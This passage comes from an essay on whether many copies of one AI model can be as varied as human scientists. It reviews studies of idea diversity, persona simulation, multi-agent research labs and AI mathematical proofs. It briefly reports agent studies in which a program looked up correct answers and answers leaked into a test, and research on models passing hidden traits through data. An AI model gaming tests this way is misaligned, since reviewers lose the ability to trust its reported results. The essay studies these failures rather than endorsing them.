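The comparison puts the agents at some disadvantage. A scientist who published in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring, but the agents could not. Each human paper also had more than a thousand others to match, while most batches contained 300 proposals. But when Zhong and colleagues enlarged some batches to the size of the human literature, the scores rose only slightly and stopped rising far below the human level.

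A batch of highly original proposals would score close to zero on matching, just as a batch with little variety could, so Zhong and colleagues measured idea diversity separately. They defined it as the weighted share of a proposal's content that didn't appear in any similar proposal in the batch. Assigning each agent a topic greatly increased idea diversity.

| Idea diversity | Machine learning systems | Automated research |
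|---|---|---|
| People's 2026 papers | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no topic | 31.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, assigned topics | 74.3% | 59.1% |
| K2 Horizon, no topic | 48.6% | 38.4% |
| K2 Horizon, assigned topics | 82.8% | 80.3% |

When the agents chose their own topics, they produced similar work, much as the undirected copies did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. With assigned topics, K2 Horizon's work was almost as varied as people's, though no batch from any model reached the human figure. So most of the missing variety returned when a person or a simple program assigned the topics.

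The agents' varied proposals also combined tasks and methods differently from human papers. In one version of the test, agents with assigned topics could also read each other's earlier proposals. In that version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on automated research contained 3,441 different pairings of a task with a method, compared with 2,871 in the same number of human papers. But they included only about half of the human papers' pairings, with common pairings given more weight.

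Reviewers' ratings give little evidence that the agents were finding good ideas that people had overlooked. Eleven reviewers read 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. They rated the expected success of the proposals at 50 out of 100 and that of the papers at 71. Proposals with no human counterpart did worst, at 47. However, the reviewers thought that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, so some of the lower ratings may reflect a prejudice against AI. The papers also had an advantage because their authors had usually tried the idea before publishing it.

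In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) made a broader comparison, between human papers and 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 12 fields from medicine to sociology. They converted each text into a list of numbers, as Hao and colleagues did, and measured the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and about 1 when the texts are unrelated. Within a research area, the average distance was 0.554 between AI ideas and 0.599 between human papers. The AI ideas were closer together than the human papers in every field except mathematics.

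Some of this difference may come from the test's design, because each AI idea started from five human papers, and an idea that draws on five papers will tend to lie between them. The models were Gemma-4-31B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B, Hermes-4-14B, Qwen3-35B-A3B and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4, the strongest of them, had the largest gap from the human papers. Combining models added little variety, since ideas from different models were on average only 0.570 apart.

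### Theories with and without a long tail

A study of theory-building gives the best evidence that people's greater variety can be useful. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, compared 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students from a range of disciplines with 25 widely used language models. The task was to predict what distinguishes academic papers that discuss racial or gender inequality from papers that don't. Each person and model chose from the same 13 features, such as the estimated share of female authors, and predicted whether each one they chose would make such a discussion more or less likely. They also picked pairs of features they expected to matter in combination, and wrote a theory to explain their choices. They could revise the theory after seeing the results.

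Li and colleagues converted the written theories into lists of numbers and used a program to find clusters. Between 92% and 100% of the AI theories belonged to a single dense core, depending on the task and on whether the results were known. Only 10% to 32% of the human theories belonged to a core, and the rest were unlike any others. The average distance between two human theories was about 2.2 times that between two AI theories. Seeing the results made the human theories somewhat more alike, but they were still much more varied than the AI theories.

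AI theories were also two to three times as long as human ones, and long texts that each mention many possible causes are likely to overlap. But people's predictions were more diverse too, by 86% on average, and writing style couldn't affect those because they were choices from a fixed list.

Random guesses would be diverse too, so Li and colleagues checked whether the differences made combined predictions more accurate. They scored accuracy from −1 to 1, with random guessing averaging 0. When predicting which single features mattered for racial inequality, the average person scored 0.411 and the average model 0.416. Combining predictions raised the human score to 0.584 but the AI score only to 0.475. People's errors partly cancelled out, as expected from the formula for independent judgements in the first section, and the models' errors did so much less.

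The advantage did not extend to pairs of features related to racial inequality. The average model scored 0.400 on these and the average person 0.128, and combining the human predictions didn't close the gap. Academics who rated a sample of the theories without knowing who wrote them also preferred the models' theories. They favoured elaborate theories, although theories with more parts were no more accurate.

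This study used 25 different models, each run once. Copies of a single model would probably have been even more alike, because differences between developers would not have added variety.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and extracted the puzzle that each one addressed. They asked 26 models for hypotheses about it. Nineteen of the models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Llama 3.1, answered without reasoning first, and their hypotheses were very similar. The hypotheses from five reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, and DeepSeek R1) varied more. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether these varied more or less than the preprint authors' own hypotheses.

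These models are all old, but the result suggests that studies of models without reasoning may exaggerate how alike newer ones are. One gap remained even with reasoning, as all 26 models were less likely than people to hypothesize that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect. Such hypotheses are rare in the published literature because journals prefer positive results. Copies of a model trained on that literature would probably all neglect them, even if their positive hypotheses varied widely.

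Bao and colleagues also sent AI-generated hypotheses to the papers' authors, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. They were more willing to adopt ideas that more closely resembled their own, even though they considered such ideas less novel. People who choose which of a model's ideas to pursue may therefore remove some of the variety among them.

### How much of the sameness is in the measure?

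Several of these findings depend on numerical distances between texts, which can be misleading. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an influential 2025 paper, *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues had asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They also tested a wide range of other prompts and found that answers to the same prompt were often very similar. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models.

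The most serious criticism concerns the comparison that Jiang and colleagues used. They treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and contrasted it with the similarity of answers to different prompts, which is typically about 0.11. But any two answers to the same prompt share a subject, and usually a length and format, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The shared prompt therefore explains much of the apparent sameness, but not all of it, because pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

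Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the answers did not form the two clusters Jiang and colleagues had described. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver appeared in only 13.6%, fewer than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other comparisons, such as a candle or a glacier, were rarer. This corrects the earlier description, but the answers still show little variety. Time was also an unusually favourable example for Jiang and colleagues, since it was among the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

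Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might have done so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but discarded them because they suspected AI had written most of them.

Finally, they showed that a different prompt can increase measured diversity without any new training. When they told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of diversity, the number of independent directions in which the answers varied, rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Some reported losses and gains in variety may therefore be only changes in how varied the wording is.

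The criticism is most damaging to Tang and Yang's comparison. It had a human baseline, but its result depends entirely on distances between texts, and a shared writing style might explain a difference as small as 0.045. Style can't explain the less varied predictions in the theory-building study, or Codex's less varied decisions about how to analyse data. The idea diversity scores of Zhong and colleagues depend on a model's judgement of the content, which has its own weaknesses, but a difference between 18% and 88% is too large for wording to explain.

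### Can a description stand in for a background?

If people's work varies because they have different backgrounds, a developer might try to vary the work of copies by describing a different background to each. Dong and Yakura (2026) tested this with metaphors in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, and included the comparison with people that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked. They recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers and the rest with 34 different first languages. Each writer completed the sentences "It feels like..." and "This is because..." for four experiences, including the most boring class they had ever taken and the messiest room they had ever lived in.

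One group worked without AI. To prevent cheating, the survey ended a writer's session the second time they switched to another window. A second group received suggestions for metaphors from GPT-4o, and a third wrote its own metaphors and got help only with the explanations.

Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same subject in its group, so a lower figure means more variety. Without AI, the figure was 0.398 for non-native speakers and 0.421 for native speakers. When AI suggested metaphors, the figures rose to 0.451 and 0.457, so both groups' metaphors became less varied and most of the difference between the groups disappeared. AI help with the explanations had little effect on the variety of the metaphors.

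The researchers then tried to simulate the writers by giving GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b a persona for each one, with the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, first language, education, income, social status, politics and experience with AI. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had received AI suggestions. The best simulation in English, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI.

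Dong and Yakura made two further attempts to increase the variety:

- **Other languages.** Some of the non-native speakers who had AI help had chosen to work in their first language. The personas of these people now wrote their metaphors in that language and translated them into English. This made all three models more varied. For Claude, the similarity figure fell to 0.528, which works out at about 80% of the human diversity. It was still well above the 0.457 of the least varied human group.
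- **Higher temperature.** Raising the temperature of GPT-4o mini and Qwen from 0.5 to 2.0 made unlikely words more common. The similarity figure levelled off at around 0.50. Only GPT-4o mini at the highest setting did better, and by then about one word in seven was gibberish.

People's writing was both varied and fluent, and raters found the non-native speakers' metaphors about as good as the native speakers'. So their extra variety did not come from bad writing.

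This result may not fully extend to science, because the task was to write a short metaphor, which requires no evidence and has no right answer. The task also asked about personal experiences. Each writer could remember a different messy room, while the personas contained only general facts and no such memories. The experiment therefore shows that a short list of characteristics is a poor replacement for a person, but a description that included memories might do better. Since all the simulations used personas, the experiment also can't show how much variety the personas added.

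Descriptions of scientists can include more relevant detail, such as what they have built and which problems their earlier work left open. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, gave a model profiles of 95 AI researchers and asked it to suggest a project for each. With brief profiles, the similarity between each suggestion and the one most like it averaged 0.704. This fell to 0.663 with detailed profiles and a choice among several candidate projects for each researcher, and to 0.608 when a program also avoided projects that resembled those it had already chosen for others. That last step depends on having access to all the suggestions, not on anyone's background. Xu and colleagues did not compare the suggestions with the researchers' own ideas, so the study can't show whether the profiles restored the variety found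 among the researchers.

Telling a model to hold an opinion also doesn't seem to make it work like a person who holds that opinion. Alizadeh and colleagues told both agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents appeared to change some of their methods, but not to the ones that anti-immigration researchers used. Those researchers tended to study the existing number of immigrants in a narrower set of countries, whereas Claude Code added countries. Neither agent's average estimate moved noticeably, which is reassuring for anyone who wants unbiased research.

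The most detailed descriptions come from interviews. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). The resulting agents predicted the participants' answers to a long social survey 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later.

A model can predict individuals accurately and still give an unrealistic spread of answers. Suppose 100 people have given very similar interviews, and 70 of them would answer yes to some question and 30 no. A model that predicts each person's most likely answer will predict yes for all 100. It will be right 70% of the time, but its predictions will show none of the disagreement. Dong and Yakura cite Park and colleagues' study among the evidence that simulated people answer more uniformly than real ones.

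*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their digital twins, which are models given extensive data about particular people. Across 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, the twins' answers again varied less than the people's. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, although detailed personal data did help the twins capture some of the differences between people. A research group made up of scientists' digital twins would therefore probably disagree less than the scientists themselves, and when a twin did hold an unusual view, the scientist it was copying often would not share it.

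## What can separate data, tools and experience give to copies?

A persona gives a copy a description of a life it hasn't lived. Developers can also give copies real differences by letting each one read, use or learn from things the others don't have. The main ways of doing this range from shallow to deep.

| What each copy gets | What changes | What the copies still share |
|---|---|---|
| Its own documents and notes | The text it responds to | All the weights |
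| Its own tools and sites | The results it can obtain | All the weights |
| Further training on its own data | Some or all of the weights | Whatever the further training does not overwrite |
| Training from the start on its own data | Everything it has learned | Any texts that both collections contain |

### Separate notes and documents

Two copies with identical weights can reach different beliefs if they have seen different results. Suppose both think a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false. Each runs an experiment that comes out positive 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 30% of the time if it is false. By Bayes's rule, a copy that gets a positive result should give the hypothesis a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. A copy that gets a negative result should give it 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or 22%. If one copy gets a positive result and the other a negative one, they have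 reason to plan different experiments, although they have probably thought of the same alternatives. If they exchange results, both arrive at 43%.

Station, an environment in which AI agents do research together, gives each agent its own history. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes teams of six agents: three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each agent starts with a research style, such as analytical or creative, and works alone for a while before it can see what the others have found. Agents leave after a limited time, and a successor running on the same model can inherit an agent's name and private notes. An agent whose record grows too long writes a summary and continues from that. Station therefore stores what an agent learns entirely as text.

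Du and Chung tested Station on questions from three papers presented at a leading machine-learning conference. One paper asked whether an AI system that solves box-pushing puzzles plans its moves internally, although nobody had built planning into it. The agents got the question and the trained system, but not the paper's findings or access to the internet. Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items, and a model counted how many the agents' final report included and supported with evidence. A human expert who assessed reports blind largely agreed with the model.

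| Share of findings recovered | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-solving system | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Hidden regularities in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How small networks remember and forget | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

In Codex Multiagent-v2, a lead agent assigns tasks to the others. AI Scientist-v2 searches under central control, and Du and Chung ran it with each of Station's three models in turn. Both systems had as much time for experiments as Station did.

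It is hard to say how much of Station's lead came from separate histories. Station also had a supervisor agent that held the others to their chosen directions, and Station periodically made its agents stop and ask whether a human researcher would find their work important. Without these two features, Station recovered 57.9% of the findings on the planning question, still far more than the other systems did. The remaining lead could come from the separate notes, the mixture of models or the archive in which agents published papers for each other. Du and Chung leave open what each part contributed. The models may also have read the planning paper in training, since it came out in 2025 (Chung co-wrote it), but the other systems ran on the same models and recovered little of it.

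Du and Chung also gave Station two questions without a paper to rediscover. Some of the agents' answers closely matched papers that human researchers released after the models' knowledge cutoff. For example, the agents found that halving the output of certain parts of an image-reading model's last two layers reduced its mistakes about what was in a picture. Other researchers had found nearly the same fix.

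The agents were less good at choosing what to study. One of the planning paper's authors rated the agents' 24 proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they concentrated on minor details. On the question about memory, the agents often tried to improve the networks' memory, which they could measure with a score, and paid less attention to how the networks forget. So agents with separate notes, different starting styles and models from three companies still shared a preference for easy questions.

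A simpler way to give copies different information is to divide up a dataset. In *No. 032* of a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) describes a project in which thousands of agents each analysed one part of an atlas of how altering genes affects cells across the brain. In a blind comparison, experts preferred these agents' interpretations to a single agent's. But thousands of agents also do far more work than one, so the comparison can't show how much dividing the data contributed.

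### Separate laboratories

A copy with its own equipment can obtain results that no text contains. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this idea to Adam, a robot system that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Two Adams with different yeast could therefore have reached different conclusions, but only about hypotheses that their shared logic could express. King thinks people are still better than AI at telling important questions from merely tractable ones, and at understanding experiments in ways they cannot put into words.

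Computing experiments are easier to set up in many places. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe Research City, a population of some ten thousand AI agents. A few hundred act as principal investigators in separate laboratories and compete for computing time. Asaria and colleagues expect agents to start out alike even when they run on different companies' models, so they assign roles. Mavericks avoid approaches others have taken, followers extend promising results, and sceptics try to refute them. A human "mayor" announces what funding is available but assigns no projects, and three AI judges score the proposals.

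The mayor first asked for ways to improve the initial training of language models and did not suggest a technique. Despite the assigned roles, the work converged on building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of from scratch.

The laboratories did get different results. An early one measured a small gain from this technique. Another rebuilt the whole training process, including the collection of texts, and found a gain more than twice as large. Its model reached a given quality with about 30% less computation than ordinary training needs. Even its comparison model, trained in the ordinary way, performed quite differently from the earlier laboratory's because the texts were different. Several laboratories then tested, without communicating with each other, whether the technique still beats ordinary training when the computation used to train the small model is included. They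 did not all get the same answer.

This is good evidence that agents can disagree usefully when each laboratory prepares its own materials, much as human laboratories do. But it comes from only a few rounds of funding, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared Research City with the same number of agents working without laboratories.

### A Society of AI Scientists

In Research City, one team designed all the laboratories. *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues released on 19 November 2026, describes an experiment in which different groups of people ran the laboratories. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, the experiment grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. The people in charge supplied hardware, money and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers.

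Over twelve weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies and posted them, with code and data, on a shared server. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had set up. Most of the experiments trained or examined openly available language models with at most 14 billion weights, so another agent could check a result by running the code.

The agents were good at this kind of checking. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. When agents recalculated the main findings of studies from the saved files, they confirmed every claim they tested. Negative results were common, and only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often. Bao and colleagues found that models rarely propose that something has no effect, but equal credit was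 evidently enough for agents to take such results seriously.

Agents were much worse at judging each other's work when they only read it. One laboratory founded a journal in the final week, and its referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these mentioned the limitation. Running the code worked better. While the referees were unavailable, the agent editing the journal read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each, such as a program that looked up the correct answers. The editor's warning prompted another agent to check its own study, and it found that answers had leaked into the test. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the agent withdrew the paper.

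In one comparison, Ahmad and colleagues had two Gemini models rate 202 agent studies and matching human preprints from the same months on a 10-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher on experimental rigour and 2.08 higher on keeping claims in line with the evidence, but 0.39 lower on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance. The small gaps in novelty and significance may not mean much, because the models were given only text, and the same study found that all 21 text-only AI judges it examined failed a basic test with scrambled text.

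The second comparison showed a much bigger gap. It compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers on continual learning, the subject the agents studied most. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A remedy that beat the best existing one appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves, without proposing a solution.

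However, this comparison is unfair to the agents. Major conferences, which favour new methods, had selected all the human papers, while the agents' studies included whatever the agents had posted. The preprints in the first comparison had not been selected this way, which may be one reason the gap in novelty was much smaller there.

About two-thirds of the agents in the 35 laboratories ran on Claude models. The laboratories' procedures clearly affected the quality of the work. The agents' papers were rated higher overall than the human preprints, but this lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Ratings of papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from those of the human preprints.

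There is less sign that the laboratories developed their own ways of thinking. Maier reports that agents shared blind spots because many ran on the same families of models. Of 552 summaries that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof of no effect, though human scientists often make this mistake too. Chains of citations were no longer than chance would produce, so the agents seldom built up a line of research over several studies. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader, much as Wen and colleagues' undirected copies converged on a few methods.

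The laboratories also had far fewer sources of difference than laboratories that keep mice. Most worked on small language models that anyone can download, and a downloaded model behaves the same everywhere. To separate the laboratory's effect from the model's, someone would have to run one model in several laboratories and several models in each laboratory, then compare the studies.

### Training that changes the weights

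Further training can give a copy habits that it does not have to write down. Developers often use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. Suppose one part of a network is a table of numbers, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA replaces it with

W + B × A

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. If r, the rank, is 8, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. A hundred copies could each learn their own B and A from a different laboratory's notebooks and still share W. Even a small correction can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

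Training on each other's output can also make copies more alike in ways nobody intended. Cloud and colleagues, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), trained one model on lists of numbers that another had written. If the model that wrote the numbers preferred cats, the other came to prefer them too. This happened when both had started from the same weights, as copies do. One of the two open questions that Du and Chung gave to Station was about this effect. The agents found that the preference passed on best at an intermediate rank, as other researchers reported independently. It did not pass on at a rank of 128, but the agents could restore the effect by training only the early layers. So if copies with separate experience learn from each other's writing, they may pick up each other's habits along with the findings.

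Continual learning comes closest to how a scientist gains experience, since a copy's weights would keep changing as it worked. The main difficulty is that new training tends to overwrite what a model already knows. Researchers had not settled on a solution by late 2026. Most of the 166 human-written papers in Ahmad and colleagues' comparison, all from 2025 and 2026 conferences, were still proposing better remedies. Station and Research City avoid the problem by storing experience in notes and records, so their agents keep only what they can put into words.

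### Starting from different texts

Training models separately on different texts would produce the deepest differences between them. Such models would not be copies, but a developer could train several with the same design. Separate training alone is not enough. In Kohli's experiment, models from different developers still shared many errors, presumably in part because they had learned from much the same writing.

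One way to restrict the texts is by date. A group led from the University of Zurich has trained a family of models called Ranke-4B, each only on writing from before a chosen year, so none has read about later events or discoveries. The earliest cutoff is 1913. The group built the models to study how people wrote and thought in the past, not to test whether they would make different discoveries.

Restricting training texts by discipline would be closer to the way scientists differ. A model trained on chemistry but not physics might classify a helium atom as Kuhn's chemist did, without first choosing to think like a chemist. But language models need an enormous amount of text, and a single discipline's writings are a small part of what exists. A developer could make up the difference with general writing, but the more of it the models shared, the more alike they would become.

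### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematics gives good reason to doubt that copies always need separate histories. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had found a blowup in 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

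This was one of many results. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI by mid-August. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, used a different list and counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. About a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so AI could do more than find exceptions to conjectures.

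Shared errors matter much less here, because Lean will reject any number of wrong proofs and accept a single right one. There are also no cells or mice whose condition could affect the result. But agents can still fail together if they all choose an approach that cannot work. Let q be the probability that an approach can work at all, and p the probability that any one agent will complete a proof if it can. If n agents all use the same approach, and otherwise succeed or fail independently, the probability of getting a proof is

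q × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

which can never exceed q. With q = 30%, p = 0.1% and 10,000 agents, the result is almost exactly 30%, and another million agents would hardly change it. If the 10,000 agents divided themselves equally among five unrelated approaches, each with the same q and p, the probability would be about 78%.

For Navier–Stokes, two mathematicians had already found an approach that worked on related problems. Most mathematicians looked for a blowup by simulating a fluid on a computer and then proving that the errors in the simulation did not matter. In a 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead developed a method that needed no computer. With his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, he combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that blows up. Their cascades needed an irregular outside force to drive the fluid, while the prize problem allows only a smooth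 one. Quanta Magazine describes the pair as oddballs in their field and reports that OpenAI's team relied heavily on their work. The agents supplied a step that people had not managed, but they built on an approach from two mathematicians who worked differently from their colleagues.

People also chose the questions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems posed by one unusual person, the travelling Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In May, for instance, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture he made in 1946.

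AI can also do more than complete human ideas. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports that Station's agents chose their own directions on 14 mathematical topics and obtained new results on several of them, along with theorems explaining why some of their constructions work. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that exists only in Lean. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a project to make the proof readable and study the new mathematics it contains. Nobody understood the proof at the time, so it can hardly have followed a familiar route.

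These successes are weaker evidence about subjects where nobody can check an answer automatically. Station's agents often preferred questions that came with a score, and proof checking gives an even clearer signal.

### Disputes over where the ideas came from

Two of the best-known AI discoveries of 2026 led to arguments over earlier human work. When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems for about a year, with a lot of help from AI. They too had started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that by 15 August they had a blowup with a smooth outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved problems of this importance.

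Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had used a smooth outside force too, because hardly anyone else was taking that approach. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer. He does not accuse OpenAI of using them and says he doesn't know whether it did.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and says that the proofs differ significantly. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes OpenAI as saying that Buckmaster's prompts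 from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough but not most of the work that led up to it. According to the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, Buckmaster and Alpöge went further in November and released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a blowup can happen with no outside force.

The other dispute concerns an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found the system by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. CNN reported in October that the system's function was still unknown. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate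 copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

Neither dispute has produced evidence of copying, and scientists often make the same discovery independently. But the Navier–Stokes case shows that a model can benefit from an unusual human approach without access to private drafts, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published theirs. It also shows how quickly a large team of agents can act on a rumour. Tao wrote on Mastodon that mathematicians may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions. If they stop, approaches as unusual as Martínez-Zoroa's will take longer to reach other mathematicians and models' training data.

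## What stays tied to separate lives?

Three features of human lives might keep scientists different from one another in a way that copies of one AI model could not match. First, nobody can copy one person's skills and hunches into another, so a mathematician who publishes a promising idea doesn't pass on most of what they know. Second, people commit much of a limited life to one line of work. Third, people's differences go back to childhood, whereas copies would add theirs to a shared base.

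### How a group can share its way to the wrong answer

Copies can pool what they learn by exchanging results and notes, as people do. A developer can also train a single set of weights on the experience of all the copies, which can't be done with people.

Even exchanging results can do harm. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. Each works on the treatment that seems more promising, so only the two who favour the new one test it. An experiment on the new treatment gives a discouraging result 40% of the time if the treatment is better than the old one, and 60% of the time if it is worse. Both researchers happen to get discouraging results, which has a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of happening.

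By Bayes's rule, each discouraging result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most hopeful researcher began with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. Two discouraging results reduce these to 0.86, a probability of 46%.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better, at the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
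| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If they share their results, all four go back to the old treatment. Working on it produces no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If they don't share, D runs another experiment and may correct the mistake.

In computer simulations of small groups, Zollman compared researchers who saw everyone's results with researchers arranged in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results. The researchers in the ring settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer.

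Copies would probably not start with such different opinions. Suppose four copies all begin with a belief of 55%, so they all test the new treatment. If they pool their results, they all give up after the first round when at least three of the four results are discouraging, which happens 18% of the time. If each sees only its own result, all four give up after the first round 2.6% of the time. But if they all begin at 45%, none of them tests the new treatment, whether or not they pool results. Keeping copies apart can preserve differences that arise by chance, but it can't make any of them try something they all think is unpromising.

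*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) objects that sharing less helps only in a narrow range of cases. Zollman's simulations compared success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which are very hard to tell apart. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better rate to 51% in groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points, and at 52.5% it disappeared. The advantage also shrank in larger groups and when each researcher collected more data at a time. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

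This suggests that thousands of copies could pool their results at little risk. However, the simulated researchers all collect independent data, which copies sharing one automated laboratory would not do.

Rosenstock and colleagues also doubt that withholding data is the best remedy even when a problem is hard. A few stubborn researchers who keep testing the less promising option can prevent the mistake, and everyone can still use all the data.

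### Six students and a virtual virus

Sharing can also do harm when the best solution combines two approaches and everyone adopts whichever one succeeds first. Derex and Boyd tested this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), using 144 students in groups of six. In a computer game, the students mixed ingredients three at a time to make a remedy for a virtual virus. Some mixtures produced a new ingredient, which led to better remedies and more new ingredients along one of two paths, A or B. To get beyond the third step on either path, a player needed the third ingredient from both.

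In half of the groups, all six players saw each other's results after each of 72 trials. The other groups were split into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's results for the first 36 trials, then individuals made short visits to other pairs.

| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| The third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
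| The third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

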